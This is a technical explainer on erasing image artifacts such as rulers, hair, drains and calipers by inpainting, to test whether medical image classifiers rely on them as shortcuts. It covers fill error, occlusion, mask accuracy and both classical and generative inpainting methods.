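# Erasing artifacts from images by inpainting to test whether a classifier relies on them

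## What erasing an artifact is meant to measure

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each possible label, such as the probability that a mole is malignant. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from thousands of labelled examples. This training doesn't restrict them to the evidence a doctor would use. If photographs of malignant moles contain a ruler more often than photographs of harmless ones, a network can do well by detecting rulers. One test for this is to erase the ruler from a photograph, fill the hole with plausible skin (a technique called inpainting), and compare the classifier's scores for the two versions. The ruler may account for only part of the difference, because the new skin is a guess and the classifier may respond to that too.

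### Artifacts and shortcuts

An *artifact* is something in an image that is not part of what the classifier has to judge. Skin photographs contain many artifacts. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) lists dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and coloured patches, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) adds band-aids and camera reflections.

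A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data and that a classifier uses even though it is irrelevant to the true answer. Artifacts often correlate with the label for clinical reasons. Dermatologists, for example, tend to measure or ink the moles that worry them. These correlations can be weak. In the skin images that Bissoto and colleagues used, the correlation with melanoma, on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0.14 for rulers, −0.10 for hair and −0.14 for coloured patches.

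The usual example in chest X-rays is the chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to let air escape after a pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air entering the space around the lung. A classifier that detects drains therefore finds patients who have already been treated. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) used an image editor to erase the pneumothorax but leave the drain, and the classifier still reported a pneumothorax. The letters that mark the left or right side of the body are another known shortcut in X-rays, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025).

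Ultrasound scans carry text and calipers, the small marks that clinicians place at the two ends of a measurement. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues, 2023) points out that both the text and the arrangement of the calipers reveal which part of the fetus the scan shows. A watermark can similarly reveal what an ordinary photograph shows. If one agency supplied most of the horse pictures in a training set, its watermark predicts "horse" almost as well as the animal does.

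Some recent models still use such cues. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) erased drawn-on hints such as arrows, boxes and circles from 200 medical images, then put the same multiple-choice questions to several vision-language models. GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.75. Other models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them, so a model can cite a cue that has little influence on its answer. Wang and colleagues add that no object is inherently an artifact. A chest tube, for example, may be what a question asks about.

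### Why comparing two groups of images does not settle the matter

The simplest test compares the classifier's performance on unedited images with and without the artifact. For chest drains, the usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance). *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier classifier that reached 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on X-rays without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports 0.85 and 0.77. For MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, Pedersen and colleagues measured a much smaller difference, 0.840 against 0.812.

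A classifier that relies on drains would detect pneumothorax better in images with a drain than in images without one, but so might a classifier that ignores drains. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and a small pneumothorax is harder to see. Images can also be sorted into the wrong group. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images by eye, three were labeled "no drain" although a drain was visible.

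In the ultrasound data of Mikolaj and colleagues, scans with and without the artifact also differed in image quality. Their classifier identified the body part in view. After training on scans with text and calipers, it was right on 97.0 percent of test scans that had such marks and 85.6 percent of those that had none. But clinicians mark the frames they intend to use, which are the better ones. On a quality scale from 0 to 10, head scans averaged 3.76 with marks and 2.92 without, and abdomen and femur scans showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained the classifier on scans with the marks removed, its accuracy on unmarked scans rose to 93.8 percent at best. They suggest that poorer image quality may explain the remaining shortfall. If so, the marks caused most of the original difference, but the first two percentages alone were not enough to establish that.

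Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use theory to show, in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, that even the best possible predictor will usually perform unequally on two groups whose data differ. Their groups are patients, but the argument also applies to images with and without a ruler. A third variable can also contribute to such a gap. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection, and the gap was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for chest drains.

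A correlation between the artifact and the classifier's output does not show that the classifier uses the artifact, and neither does a correlation with its accuracy. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, describe a model that detects pneumonia from opacities in the lung and ignores the side marker in the corner. If the model is audited at a hospital where most pneumonia patients happen to have one type of marker, its output will correlate strongly with the marker, although adding or removing the marker would not change the output. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, point out that if pacemakers and text markers usually appear together, a comparison of performance cannot show which of them the classifier uses. They instead change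 a single image, keeping the patient, the disease and the camera the same.

### The edited image and the measured gap

Let x be the contaminated image, a grid of pixel values. The *mask* m is a grid of the same size, with 1 at every pixel to be replaced and 0 everywhere else. The *inpainter* g is the algorithm or model that receives the image and the mask and produces new pixels, and the pixels that it puts inside the mask are the *fill*. The edited image is

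x' = (1 − m)x + m g(x, m)

with all multiplications done pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the second term vanishes and the original pixel stays. Where m is 1, the first term vanishes and the inpainter's pixel takes its place. Weng and colleagues use a formula of the same form inside their own method.

The formula's first term copies the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask, which confines the edit to the masked region. This step, known as *pixel restoration*, is needed because many modern inpainters return a whole new picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) explains that the network compresses and rebuilds the entire picture, so even the background of an ordinary inpainted image differs from that of a photograph.

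The result x' is a *removal counterfactual*, an edited copy that shows what the contaminated image might have looked like without the artifact. Now let f be the classifier's score for one label, say malignancy. The classifier is *frozen*, which means that it receives no further training during the test. The *measured gap* is

f(x) − f(x').

A positive gap means that the score fell when the artifact went.

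### Artifact effect and fill error

What the researcher wants to know is slightly different. Let x* be the photograph that the same camera would have taken at the same moment if the artifact had not been there. Usually nobody took that photograph. The *artifact effect* is f(x) − f(x*), the change in score that the artifact really causes. To relate it to the measured gap, subtract f(x*) and add it back:

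f(x) − f(x') = f(x) − f(x*) + f(x*) − f(x')

and group the terms:

f(x) − f(x') = [f(x) − f(x*)] + [f(x*) − f(x')]

The first bracket is the artifact effect. The second is the *fill error*, the part of the measured gap that comes from the fill differing from the true photograph. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any classifier, inpainter and image.

An invented example shows what is at stake. A classifier gives a photograph with a ruler a malignancy score of 0.70. After the fill the score is 0.58. Suppose that the true clean photograph would have scored 0.66. Then

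0.70 − 0.58 = (0.70 − 0.66) + (0.66 − 0.58)

0.12 = 0.04 + 0.08

The fill accounts for two thirds of the measured gap, so a researcher who sees only 0.70 and 0.58 would estimate the ruler's influence at three times its true size. A fill error can also hide the ruler's influence. If the filled image had scored 0.70 (again an invented number), the artifact effect of 0.04 and a fill error of −0.04 would cancel, and the measured gap of zero would suggest that the ruler had no influence.

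Without x*, the identity is one equation with two unknowns, but a limit on the fill error also limits the artifact effect. If the fill error is between −0.03 and 0.03, a measured gap of 0.12 means the artifact effect is between 0.09 and 0.15. Researchers can estimate such a limit from *control fills*, which are inpainted regions on images that never held the artifact.

Averaging signed differences in score over many images cancels fill errors that push the score in opposite directions, but not errors that always push it the same way. Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on skin images in which rulers were associated with malignancy to different degrees. They then erased the ruler from test images that had one and added a ruler to those that didn't. The average absolute change in score was 0.19 when every malignant training image had a ruler, and still 0.09 when the training images were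 balanced so that rulers were unrelated to the diagnosis. The second figure can hardly measure a shortcut, since the balanced training data offered none. For the images that had contained a ruler, the average signed difference was 0.15 in the first case and −0.04 in the second. The signed average separates the two classifiers far better because movements in opposite directions offset each other.

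Fill error can be very large. In *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation*, Matsuoka, Farina and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's gpt-image-1 to remove labels outside the hand from 200 X-rays of children's hands, then estimated the children's bone age from the edited images. The average error rose from 6.26 to 30.11 months. The mask covered the whole image, so the formula above restored none of the original pixels, and the model redrew the bones so that they looked more mature, in some cases with fused growth plates. The researchers made three edited versions of each X-ray, and the age estimates for the same child had an average standard deviation of 8.77 months across the three. Since f(x) and f(x*) are fixed for a given X-ray, all of that variation comes from the fill error.

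Fill error also includes changes to the disease. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator may alter the features of the disease along with the artifact if the two often appeared together in its training data. An inpainter that has seen drains mostly next to collapsed lungs may erase the drain and also make the lung look healthy. The classifier's score then drops because the signs of disease are gone, so the measured gap overstates how much the classifier relies on the drain.

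Occasionally x* does exist. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) used 110 screen recordings of ultrasound examinations in which the clinician froze the picture and then added text and calipers. The first and last frames of the frozen stretch show the same scan without and with the marks. Their model outlines organs instead of choosing a label, but the same comparison applies. If the marks had no effect, the two outlines would overlap by 100 percent on the measure they used. The average overlap was 89 percent for the head and 82 percent for the cervix. The comparison involved no inpainting, so fill error cannot explain the result.

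### Artifacts that hide something

Even with a perfect fill, where x' equals x*, the measured gap would not purely measure shortcut use. When dark hair crosses a mole, erasing the hair also uncovers the tissue underneath. If that tissue contains an irregular border, even a classifier that has never associated hair with any diagnosis will correctly change its score. This change is due to occlusion, and it is part of the artifact effect. According to *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), hair and ruler marks obstruct the features that matter for diagnosis. In the fetal scans of Mikolaj and colleagues, the text and calipers lie on top of the most relevant part of the picture.

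How much occlusion matters depends on where the artifact lies. A ruler along the edge of the photograph hides only healthy skin, so a large artifact effect there is good evidence of a shortcut. An equally large effect for hair across a lesion is ambiguous, because the hair also hides part of the lesion. The fill is also least reliable there, because the inpainter has to generate the diagnostic tissue under the hair.

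### Erasing compared with pasting

The opposite experiment adds an artifact to a clean photograph, so the clean version is a real photograph with no inpainting errors. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, took this approach because they considered removing artifacts "a very complicated task". They added black frames, rulers and red circles to 884 skin images. The frames moved the prediction by more than 30 percentage points on average and switched it from benign to malignant for 197 images. Rulers moved it by only 1 to 2 points on average, though by as much as 22 in single images. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add artifacts and found that melanoma classifiers were most sensitive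 to ink, rulers and patches.

Pasting has its own weaknesses. The pasted object may not resemble the real one. Mikołajczyk and colleagues, for example, gave every image the same black frame, in the same size and position. The object may also cover the lesion. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), which both erased and pasted colour patches, discarded 131 of its 492 pasted images for this reason.

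Results from pasting artifacts onto clean photographs also may not hold for photographs that contained artifacts when they were taken. Clean photographs often come from patients whose doctors saw nothing to measure or mark, and an artifact's effect can vary with the kind of image. Janizek and colleagues, for example, added blue and purple dots imitating surgical ink to computer-generated pictures of skin and showed them to the model OpenFlamingo. The dots raised the malignancy score on dark skin whether or not the prompt contained worked examples, but on light skin only when it contained none.

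Erasing starts from those photographs, which contain the real ruler in its original position and lighting, beside the lesion a doctor chose to measure. If a classifier has flagged a hundred such photographs as malignant, erasing the rulers can help determine how many of those results depended on them, which pasting rulers into other patients' photographs cannot do, provided that the fill error is small.

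## Marking the artifact and filling it by classical methods

To erase a hair or a ruler, a detector first marks its pixels, and an inpainter then estimates the colours underneath. Classical inpainters compute these colours from the rest of the same picture, using fixed rules and no training images. Mistakes in either step make the fill less accurate. In *Dermascopic hair disocclusion using inpainting* (2008), Wighton, Lee and Atkins tested two inpainting methods on real hairs and on simulated ones, whose positions they knew exactly. Both methods did much better on the simulated hairs, and the researchers concluded that finding the hair pixels was the weak point.

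### Finding hair

Many hair detectors follow DullRazor, a free program that Lee and colleagues described in 1997. It finds hair with greyscale closing, which moves a small window over the image twice. In the first pass, each pixel takes the highest brightness inside its window. In the second pass, which runs on the result of the first, each pixel takes the lowest. A dark line narrower than the window disappears in the first pass and doesn't return, while larger dark areas shrink and then grow back.

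Take a row of skin pixels with a brightness of 200, crossed by a hair one pixel wide:

200, 200, 90, 200, 200

With a window three pixels wide, closing turns the whole row into 200s. Subtracting the original row from the closed one leaves

0, 0, 110, 0, 0

This difference is the black-hat image, and it is bright wherever the photograph had a thin dark structure. Thresholding turns it into a mask by setting every pixel above a chosen value to 1. The last step, dilation, enlarges the mask by adding the pixels next to it.

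*A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* gives typical settings of a cross-shaped window of 17 by 17 pixels and a threshold of 10, followed by dilation. *Melanoma segmentation using deep learning with test-time augmentations and conditional random fields* (Ashraf, Waris and colleagues, 2022) used the same filter and a threshold to remove hair before training networks to outline lesions. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) used a smaller window of 8 by 8 pixels to bring out both hair and shadows, and increased the contrast before applying the threshold.

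These settings determine which hairs the filter misses. Closing doesn't remove a hair wider than the window, so the subtraction leaves nothing. Blond or white hair can be as bright as the skin around it, leaving no dark line to find. Jaworek-Korjakowska, Wojcicka and colleagues write in *Skin Hair dataset* that DullRazor works only on thick, dark hair.

A low threshold catches fainter hairs, but also other thin dark lines. Many moles contain a pigment network, a honeycomb of fine brown lines that dermatologists examine for signs of melanoma. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* warns that pigment networks, blood vessels and streaks can resemble hair.

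Ashour, Abd El-Wahab and colleagues (2022), in *Cascaded Hough Transform-Based Hair Mask Generation and Harmonic Inpainting*, added a test of shape. They divided the image into blocks of 50 by 50 pixels, small enough that even a curved hair is nearly straight inside each one. In each block, they applied the Hough transform, which counts how many marked pixels lie on each possible line. They closed gaps of up to 5 pixels and discarded pieces shorter than 5 pixels, which removes specks but would not remove a long line of pigment.

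Learned segmenters are neural networks trained on images with marked hair to produce a mask. For hair and rulers, *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* used the network ChimeraNet, and annotators corrected its masks where necessary. In an earlier evaluation, ChimeraNet classified 98.23 percent of pixels correctly, but its Jaccard index, the area that the predicted and true masks share divided by the area that they cover together, was only 0.65. The two figures differ so much because most pixels are bare skin, so if hair covers 5 percent of an image, a mask that marks no hair is still 95 percent accurate.

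*Hair removal in dermoscopic images using SegFormer and inpainting* (Ollamberganov, Utemuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dice score of 0.967 for a newer segmenter, against 0.781 for DullRazor. The Dice score is twice the area shared by two masks, divided by the sum of their areas. If the detected and true hair masks are the same size, a score of 0.967 means that the detector misses 3.3 percent of the hair pixels and marks an equal number of skin pixels as hair. At 0.781, each error equals about 22 percent of the hair pixels.

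Such scores may not carry over to other kinds of images. Most of these networks were trained on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier on the skin. *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images* (2026) reports that these networks perform poorly on ordinary skin photographs, in which hair is shorter, contrast is lower and the lighting varies.

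### Finding ink, text, rulers and patches

Colour is enough to find some artifacts. In the fetal ultrasound scans of Mikolaj and colleagues, the text and calipers over the relevant part of the image were always yellow, on a mostly grey scan. The researchers converted each image to hue, saturation and value (brightness) and selected the yellow pixels with a threshold to make a mask. They then dilated the mask with a 3 by 3 window, which also joined its neighbouring pieces.

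Ink on skin is harder to mark because skin and lesions have colours of their own. In *DermArtifactDB*, Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) looked for ink with two thresholds, a loose one that selected all bluish pixels and a strict one that selected only the strongly coloured ones. An image counted as containing ink if the strict selection had more than 300 pixels and was more than 40 percent as large as the loose one. They ran this test in three colour spaces and took the majority result. They used it to label whole images, but the same thresholds also yield a rough mask.

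Gómez-Martínez and colleagues also list what annotators most often confuse with each artifact. For ink, this includes the blue-white veil, a bluish haze inside a lesion that dermatologists regard as a warning sign of melanoma. A colour threshold that mistakes the veil for ink would erase some of the best evidence in the image. The annotators for *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* drew the masks for all 621 inked images by hand instead of using thresholds.

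For rulers, Gómez-Martínez and colleagues used the Hough transform to find short straight segments and kept those within 10 degrees of the most common direction. Straight dark hairs can also meet these criteria. For coloured patches they again used colour thresholds, but first excluded the lesion with a separate segmenter.

Superpixel segmentation is another way to mark a coloured patch. It divides the image into small regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, whose borders tend to follow visible edges. A patch has a fairly uniform colour and a sharp edge, so it usually forms one region or a few, which a person or a colour rule then selects whole. The resulting mask has fewer holes than one made pixel by pixel. The mask is inaccurate where a region straddles the edge of the patch, because selecting that region includes some skin and omitting it leaves out part of the patch.

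### Masks that cover too little or too much

An inpainter treats every pixel outside the mask as correct. If the mask is too tight, a rim of the artifact remains outside it, and the inpainter uses the rim's colour to fill the hole. The result is often a paler, blurred copy of the artifact. The classifier may still respond to this copy, so the measured gap tends to shrink.

Dou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Well-Posed Fourth-Order Navier-Stokes Model for Image Inpainting*, had a similar problem when they filled large holes one narrow stripe at a time. The method failed unless they first provisionally filled the entire hole, because the solver otherwise treated the black gaps between the stripes as real image content.

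Rims are common because artifacts rarely end at a sharp edge. A hair casts a soft shadow, camera blur and resizing mix hair and skin along the border, and image compression can leave a faint halo around dark lines. These pixels differ so little from skin that they often fall below the threshold. Wighton and colleagues suggested that detectors may need to account for the partial shadow beside real hairs, and Ollamberganov and colleagues trained their network to mark shadows as well as hair.

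Dilation also covers the rim, but it enlarges the mask quickly. One dilation with a 3 by 3 window adds a pixel on each side, so a hair 4 pixels wide gets a mask 6 pixels wide. After three dilations the mask is 10 pixels wide, two and a half times the width of the hair. Masking more of the image can itself bias the measured gap.

A mask that is too loose, or that includes pigment lines mistaken for hair, removes diagnostic tissue from the image. The resulting fill error can inflate the measured gap or hide a real artifact effect. Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed thresholds sometimes left hairs in place and sometimes erased important lesion details.

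Where the artifact lies on plain skin far from the lesion, a generous mask is usually safer, because the extra pixels contain little that the classifier needs. For hair across a lesion, a mask that is too large or too small is a serious error, so checking it by eye is worth the time. For dark corners, *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* had reviewers inspect each image's mask and correct those that extended into usable skin or left some of the darkening uncovered.

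### Interpolation and harmonic filling

DullRazor fills each hair pixel by linear interpolation. It finds the nearest hair-free pixel on either side, at right angles to the hair, and blends the two according to distance. If a hair is three pixels wide and the skin has a brightness of 160 on one side and 200 on the other, the three filled pixels become 170, 180 and 190. Bilinear interpolation extends the same idea to two directions.

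This works well for a single hair on plain skin, but Wighton and colleagues describe three weaknesses. The colours are wrong where the skin's shading runs at an angle to the hair. Streaks can appear because nothing keeps neighbouring filled pixels consistent with one another. Where many hairs cross, there is no obvious direction in which to interpolate.

Harmonic filling needs no direction. It requires every filled pixel to equal the average of its four neighbours, which is the pixel version of Laplace's equation,

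∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0

where u is the brightness and x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions. The inputs are the mask and the ring of pixels around it, and the output is a smooth surface that joins the ring. In a single row, each pixel has only two neighbours. Take the same hair, with unknown pixels b, c and d:

160, b, c, d, 200

The three conditions are

b = (160 + c)/2

c = (b + d)/2

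d = (c + 200)/2

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives c = 90 + c/2, so c = 180, and then b = 170 and d = 190. In one row, this gives the same straight line as DullRazor, but in a whole image every pixel on the ring influences every pixel in the hole.

The same row also shows the damage from a tight mask. Suppose that the hair has a brightness of 60 and the mask misses its leftmost pixel. The solver now treats b = 60 as skin, and the equations give c = 107 and d = 153 after rounding. The row becomes

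160, 60, 107, 153, 200

A dark line remains, with a gradual fade on one side where the rest of the hair used to be.

Ashour and colleagues describe harmonic filling equivalently as the fill with the smallest sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. For the row 160, 170, 180, 190, 200, this sum is 4 × 10² = 400. If the hair had covered a sharp lesion border, the true row might have been 160, 160, 160, 200, 200, which has a sum of 40² = 1,600. The method therefore replaces the border with a gradual slope. No filled pixel can be darker than the darkest pixel on the ring or brighter than the brightest, so a dark dot entirely under the mask also disappears.

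These errors are small where the mask covers a thin hair on plain skin. Harmonic filling leaves a smooth area without pores or skin lines where it replaces a wide ruler, and it blurs the lines of a pigment network that cross the mask.

### Telea's method and Navier–Stokes inpainting

Telea's *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method* (2004) describes a fast method for repairing small damaged areas. It uses a procedure named fast marching to calculate how far each missing pixel is from the edge of the mask, and fills the closest pixels first. Each filled pixel then helps to fill the next.

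The value of a missing pixel p is a weighted average of predictions from the nearby pixels q that already have a value. Hocking, Holding and Schönlieb (2017), in *Numerical analysis of shell-based geometric image inpainting algorithms and their semi-implicit extension*, write it as

u(p) = Σ w(p, q) [u(q) + ∇u(q) · (p − q)] / Σ w(p, q)

Here ∇u(q) is the gradient, the rate at which brightness changes around q. The term in square brackets extends that trend in a straight line from q to p. The weight w is the product of three factors. The first falls with the square of the distance between p and q. The second is larger when the line from p to q is perpendicular to the mask's edge, and the third is larger when p and q are at similar distances from the original edge.

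Suppose the estimate from one neighbour, 1 pixel away, is a brightness of 155, and the estimate from another, 2 pixels away, is 150. With only the distance factor, the weights are 1 and 1/4, and the filled value is (155 + 0.25 × 150)/1.25 = 154.

None of the three weights depends on the direction of lines in the picture. Hocking and colleagues show that the method therefore extends a line at right angles to the mask's edge, whatever its original direction. They masked the middle of a line slanted at 63 degrees to the horizontal in one test and 73 degrees in another, and both times Telea's method blurred the two ends and failed to reconnect them. Lines also broke when the mask was very thin. Near strong edges the gradient is large, so the straight-line predictions can overshoot and produce bright or dark spots. A hair over a pigment network involves all these conditions, with slanted lines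 and strong edges at each crossing.

Navier–Stokes inpainting, from Bertalmío, Bertozzi and Sapiro, in *Navier-Stokes, Fluid Dynamics, and Image and Video Inpainting* (2001), does take the direction of lines into account. It continues isophotes, which are lines of equal brightness, from the surrounding picture into the hole. The name comes from the equations for the flow of fluids. The method treats brightness I like the stream function of a fluid, whose contour lines are the paths along which the fluid moves. The quantity that flows is ω = −ΔI. The Laplacian ΔI measures how far a pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. In the form that Dou and colleagues give, ω changes according to

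∂ω/∂t + v · ∇ω = ν Δω

where t counts the solver's steps, v points along the isophotes and ν is a small constant. The term with v carries ω into the hole along the isophotes, and the term with ν smooths it slightly. The solver then looks for the brightness values that satisfy −ΔI = ω inside the hole and match the original pixels at its edge. If ω were zero throughout the hole, this would be Laplace's equation again, and the result would be the harmonic fill.

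Wighton and colleagues compared an earlier algorithm of this family, which also continues structure along isophotes, with DullRazor's interpolation. They drew between 1 and 196 black lines across an image of a harmless mole. When the lines covered 2 percent of the image, the average error per colour channel was about 4.0 brightness levels for the isophote method and 5.3 for DullRazor. At 58 percent coverage, the errors were 5.7 and 8.6. Over all the tests, DullRazor's error was about a third larger. The isophote method's advantage depends on finding isophotes to continue, but those on the two sides of a wide ruler may not match, and the method can't recreate fine texture.

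### Copying patches from elsewhere in the image

Exemplar-based methods fill the hole with copies of small patches from the same picture. The algorithm picks a point on the edge of the hole, usually one where a strong line enters or where many surrounding pixels are present. It then searches the intact part of the picture for the patch that best matches the pixels around that point, copies the missing pixels from that patch, and repeats until the hole is full.

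The output has real texture, including pores and skin lines, which makes the approach attractive for wide artifacts. *Computer Aided Diagnostic Support System for Skin Cancer*, a 2013 review, suggests it for ruler marks. According to Hocking and colleagues, exemplar methods carry texture well across large gaps but can create errors in images with strong edges and can be needlessly slow for thin masks.

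When testing a classifier, the main danger is that the copied texture looks realistic but belongs somewhere else. A patch from the lesion may end up in healthy skin, or plain skin may interrupt a pigment network. If the mask missed a hair, the algorithm can copy that hair into the hole. Wighton and colleagues decided against texture methods because, although the results look better, the methods make larger assumptions about the hidden image, which could bias any later analysis.

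### How papers score the fill

To measure how accurate a fill is, researchers need the true photograph x*. Hair-removal papers often create this situation by adding hair to a clean image, removing it and comparing the result x' with the original. The basic measure is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/N) Σ (x'ᵢ − x*ᵢ)²

where N is the number of pixel values and i runs over all of them. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, converts it to decibels:

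PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE)

A higher PSNR is better, and an increase of 10 decibels means that the mean squared error is ten times smaller. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two images:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The covariance indicates whether bright and dark pixels occur in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

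Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues cut real hairs out of some skin images and placed them on 77 clean ones, making 252 test cases with hair of different colours and densities. They compared Telea's method and Navier–Stokes with two neural networks, R-MNet and Hair SinGAN.

| Fill | MSE | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telea | 7.11 | 40.56 | 0.959 |
| Navier–Stokes | 7.38 | 40.31 | 0.959 |
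| R-MNet | 23.74 | 40.66 | 0.960 |
| Hair SinGAN | 53.74 | 34.49 | 0.881 |

Telea and Navier–Stokes have almost equal scores here. R-MNet has the highest PSNR but more than three times Telea's MSE. This could happen if it filled a few images very badly, because averaging decibels gives such failures less weight than averaging squared errors does. The researchers judged Hair SinGAN's fills the hardest to spot by eye, although the method scored worst on every measure. All the methods performed worst where hair crossed the lesion.

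These scores cover the whole image, most of which needed no repair. If the mask covers a fraction c of the image and the rest is unchanged, the PSNR of the whole image is 10 log₁₀(1/c) decibels higher than the PSNR inside the mask. If the mask covers 5 percent, the difference is 13 decibels, and Telea's MSE of 7.11 would correspond to 142 inside the mask, a typical error of about 12 brightness levels.

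Dou and colleagues tested how the width of the hole affects inpainting, using 100 everyday photographs. Telea's method reached 26.15 decibels on cracks 8 to 12 pixels wide and 20.72 on large blocks. The cracks covered about 14.6 percent of the image and the blocks 20 percent, which explains roughly 1.4 decibels of the difference. The remaining 4 decibels correspond to a squared error per missing pixel about 2.5 times as large in the blocks. The researchers' improved version of Navier–Stokes gained 1.17 decibels over Telea on cracks but only 0.08 on blocks, so a better equation helps far more with thin artifacts such as hairs than with wide ones such as rulers.

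They also tested an exemplar method on six paintings with a fifth of the area missing. It reached only 20.6 decibels, while Telea's method averaged 26.7 on the full set of 42. But the exemplar method did better on LPIPS, which compares images by the features that a neural network extracts, scoring 0.112 to Telea's 0.132 (lower is better). The patches it copies can look right even when they put details in the wrong place.

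Scores from different papers are hard to compare. DullRazor's peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 24.1 decibels in the tests of Ollamberganov and colleagues and between 43 and 46 in those of Ashour and colleagues. For some of their results, Ashour and colleagues used DullRazor's output as the reference image, so a high score there shows agreement with DullRazor rather than with real skin. They also report a mean squared error (MSE) of 112.59 together with a PSNR of 58.62 decibels, but the PSNR formula gives 27.6 decibels for that MSE.

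### Recovering pixels under a semi-transparent mark

All of these fills discard the pixels under the mask. That is unavoidable for an opaque ruler, but a watermark or thin ink often lets some of the picture show through. In that case, it may be possible to calculate the hidden pixel instead of guessing it. The usual model is a blend,

y = a w + (1 − a)x

where y is the pixel in the contaminated image, w is the colour of the mark and a is its opacity, from 0 for invisible to 1 for opaque. In this formula, x stands for the hidden pixel. If w and a are known and a is below 1, then

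x = (y − a w)/(1 − a)

For example, a white watermark with w = 255 and a = 0.4 over a pixel of 150 gives y = 102 + 90 = 192. Subtracting 102 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the original value of 150.

A digital watermark is often identical in every picture from the same source, which makes w and a easier to find. Over a black area, where x = 0, the blend gives y = a w. Over a white area, where x = 255, it gives y = a w + 255(1 − a). The two values differ by 255(1 − a). In the example, the readings are 102 and 255, so 1 − a = 153/255 = 0.6, a = 0.4, and w = 102/0.4 = 255.

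The difficulty is noise. If the recorded value is y + e instead of y, where e is a small error, the calculation returns

(y + e − a w)/(1 − a) = x + e/(1 − a)

so the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a). An error of 2 brightness levels becomes 3.3 at an opacity of 0.4, 20 at 0.9 and 40 at 0.95. At an opacity of 1, the pixel contains no information about what lies underneath, and only inpainting remains.

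Undoing the blend amplifies only the errors that entered after it. Software adds a watermark after the camera has taken the picture, so the camera's noise is already part of x and returns at its original strength, while later errors, mainly from rounding and compression, grow. Ink is already on the skin when the camera takes the picture, so the camera's noise grows too.

Errors in the estimated opacity have a similar effect. If the estimate of a is too high by a small amount d, the recovered pixel is off by about d(x − w)/(1 − a). In the watermark example, estimating the opacity as 0.42 instead of 0.40 gives a pixel value of 146 instead of 150. At a true opacity of 0.9, the same 0.02 error would put the pixel off by more than 20 levels. Because the pixel error depends on x − w, it varies with the picture underneath and can leave a faint outline of the mark.

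The blend is also a less accurate description of ink than of a watermark, because ink absorbs some colours more than others, so each colour channel needs its own opacity, and because the ink's thickness varies along a stroke. The calculation can come close to the true photograph when the watermark is known and its opacity is low, but inpainting is usually better for ink or wherever the opacity approaches 1.

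## Filling with generative models

Classical inpainters build a fill from the pixels around the hole, so they cannot restore a freckle or a patch of pigment that lay entirely under the ruler. A generative model is a neural network that learns from many images what such details look like and can draw new ones. Its fills usually look like real skin, but they may not match the skin the ruler covered, and a second run on the same photograph can give a different result.

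### One fill among many

The visible part of a photograph limits what could be under the mask but rarely determines it. A ruler beside a mole may cover plain skin, a few hairs or the mole's outer edge. Let v be the visible pixels and h the hidden ones. The distribution p(h | v) gives the probability of each possible h given v. A generative inpainter draws one sample from its approximation of this distribution.

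Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, developed a method for finding the regions of an image that matter most to a classifier. They define the classifier's output without a region as the average over everything that the region might have contained:

f(v) = E[f(v, h)], with h drawn from p(h | v)

where E stands for the average. To apply this to an artifact, a researcher draws K fills, runs the frozen classifier on each edited image and averages the scores:

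F = [f(x'₁) + f(x'₂) + … + f(x'ₖ)]/K

The measured gap is then f(x) − F.

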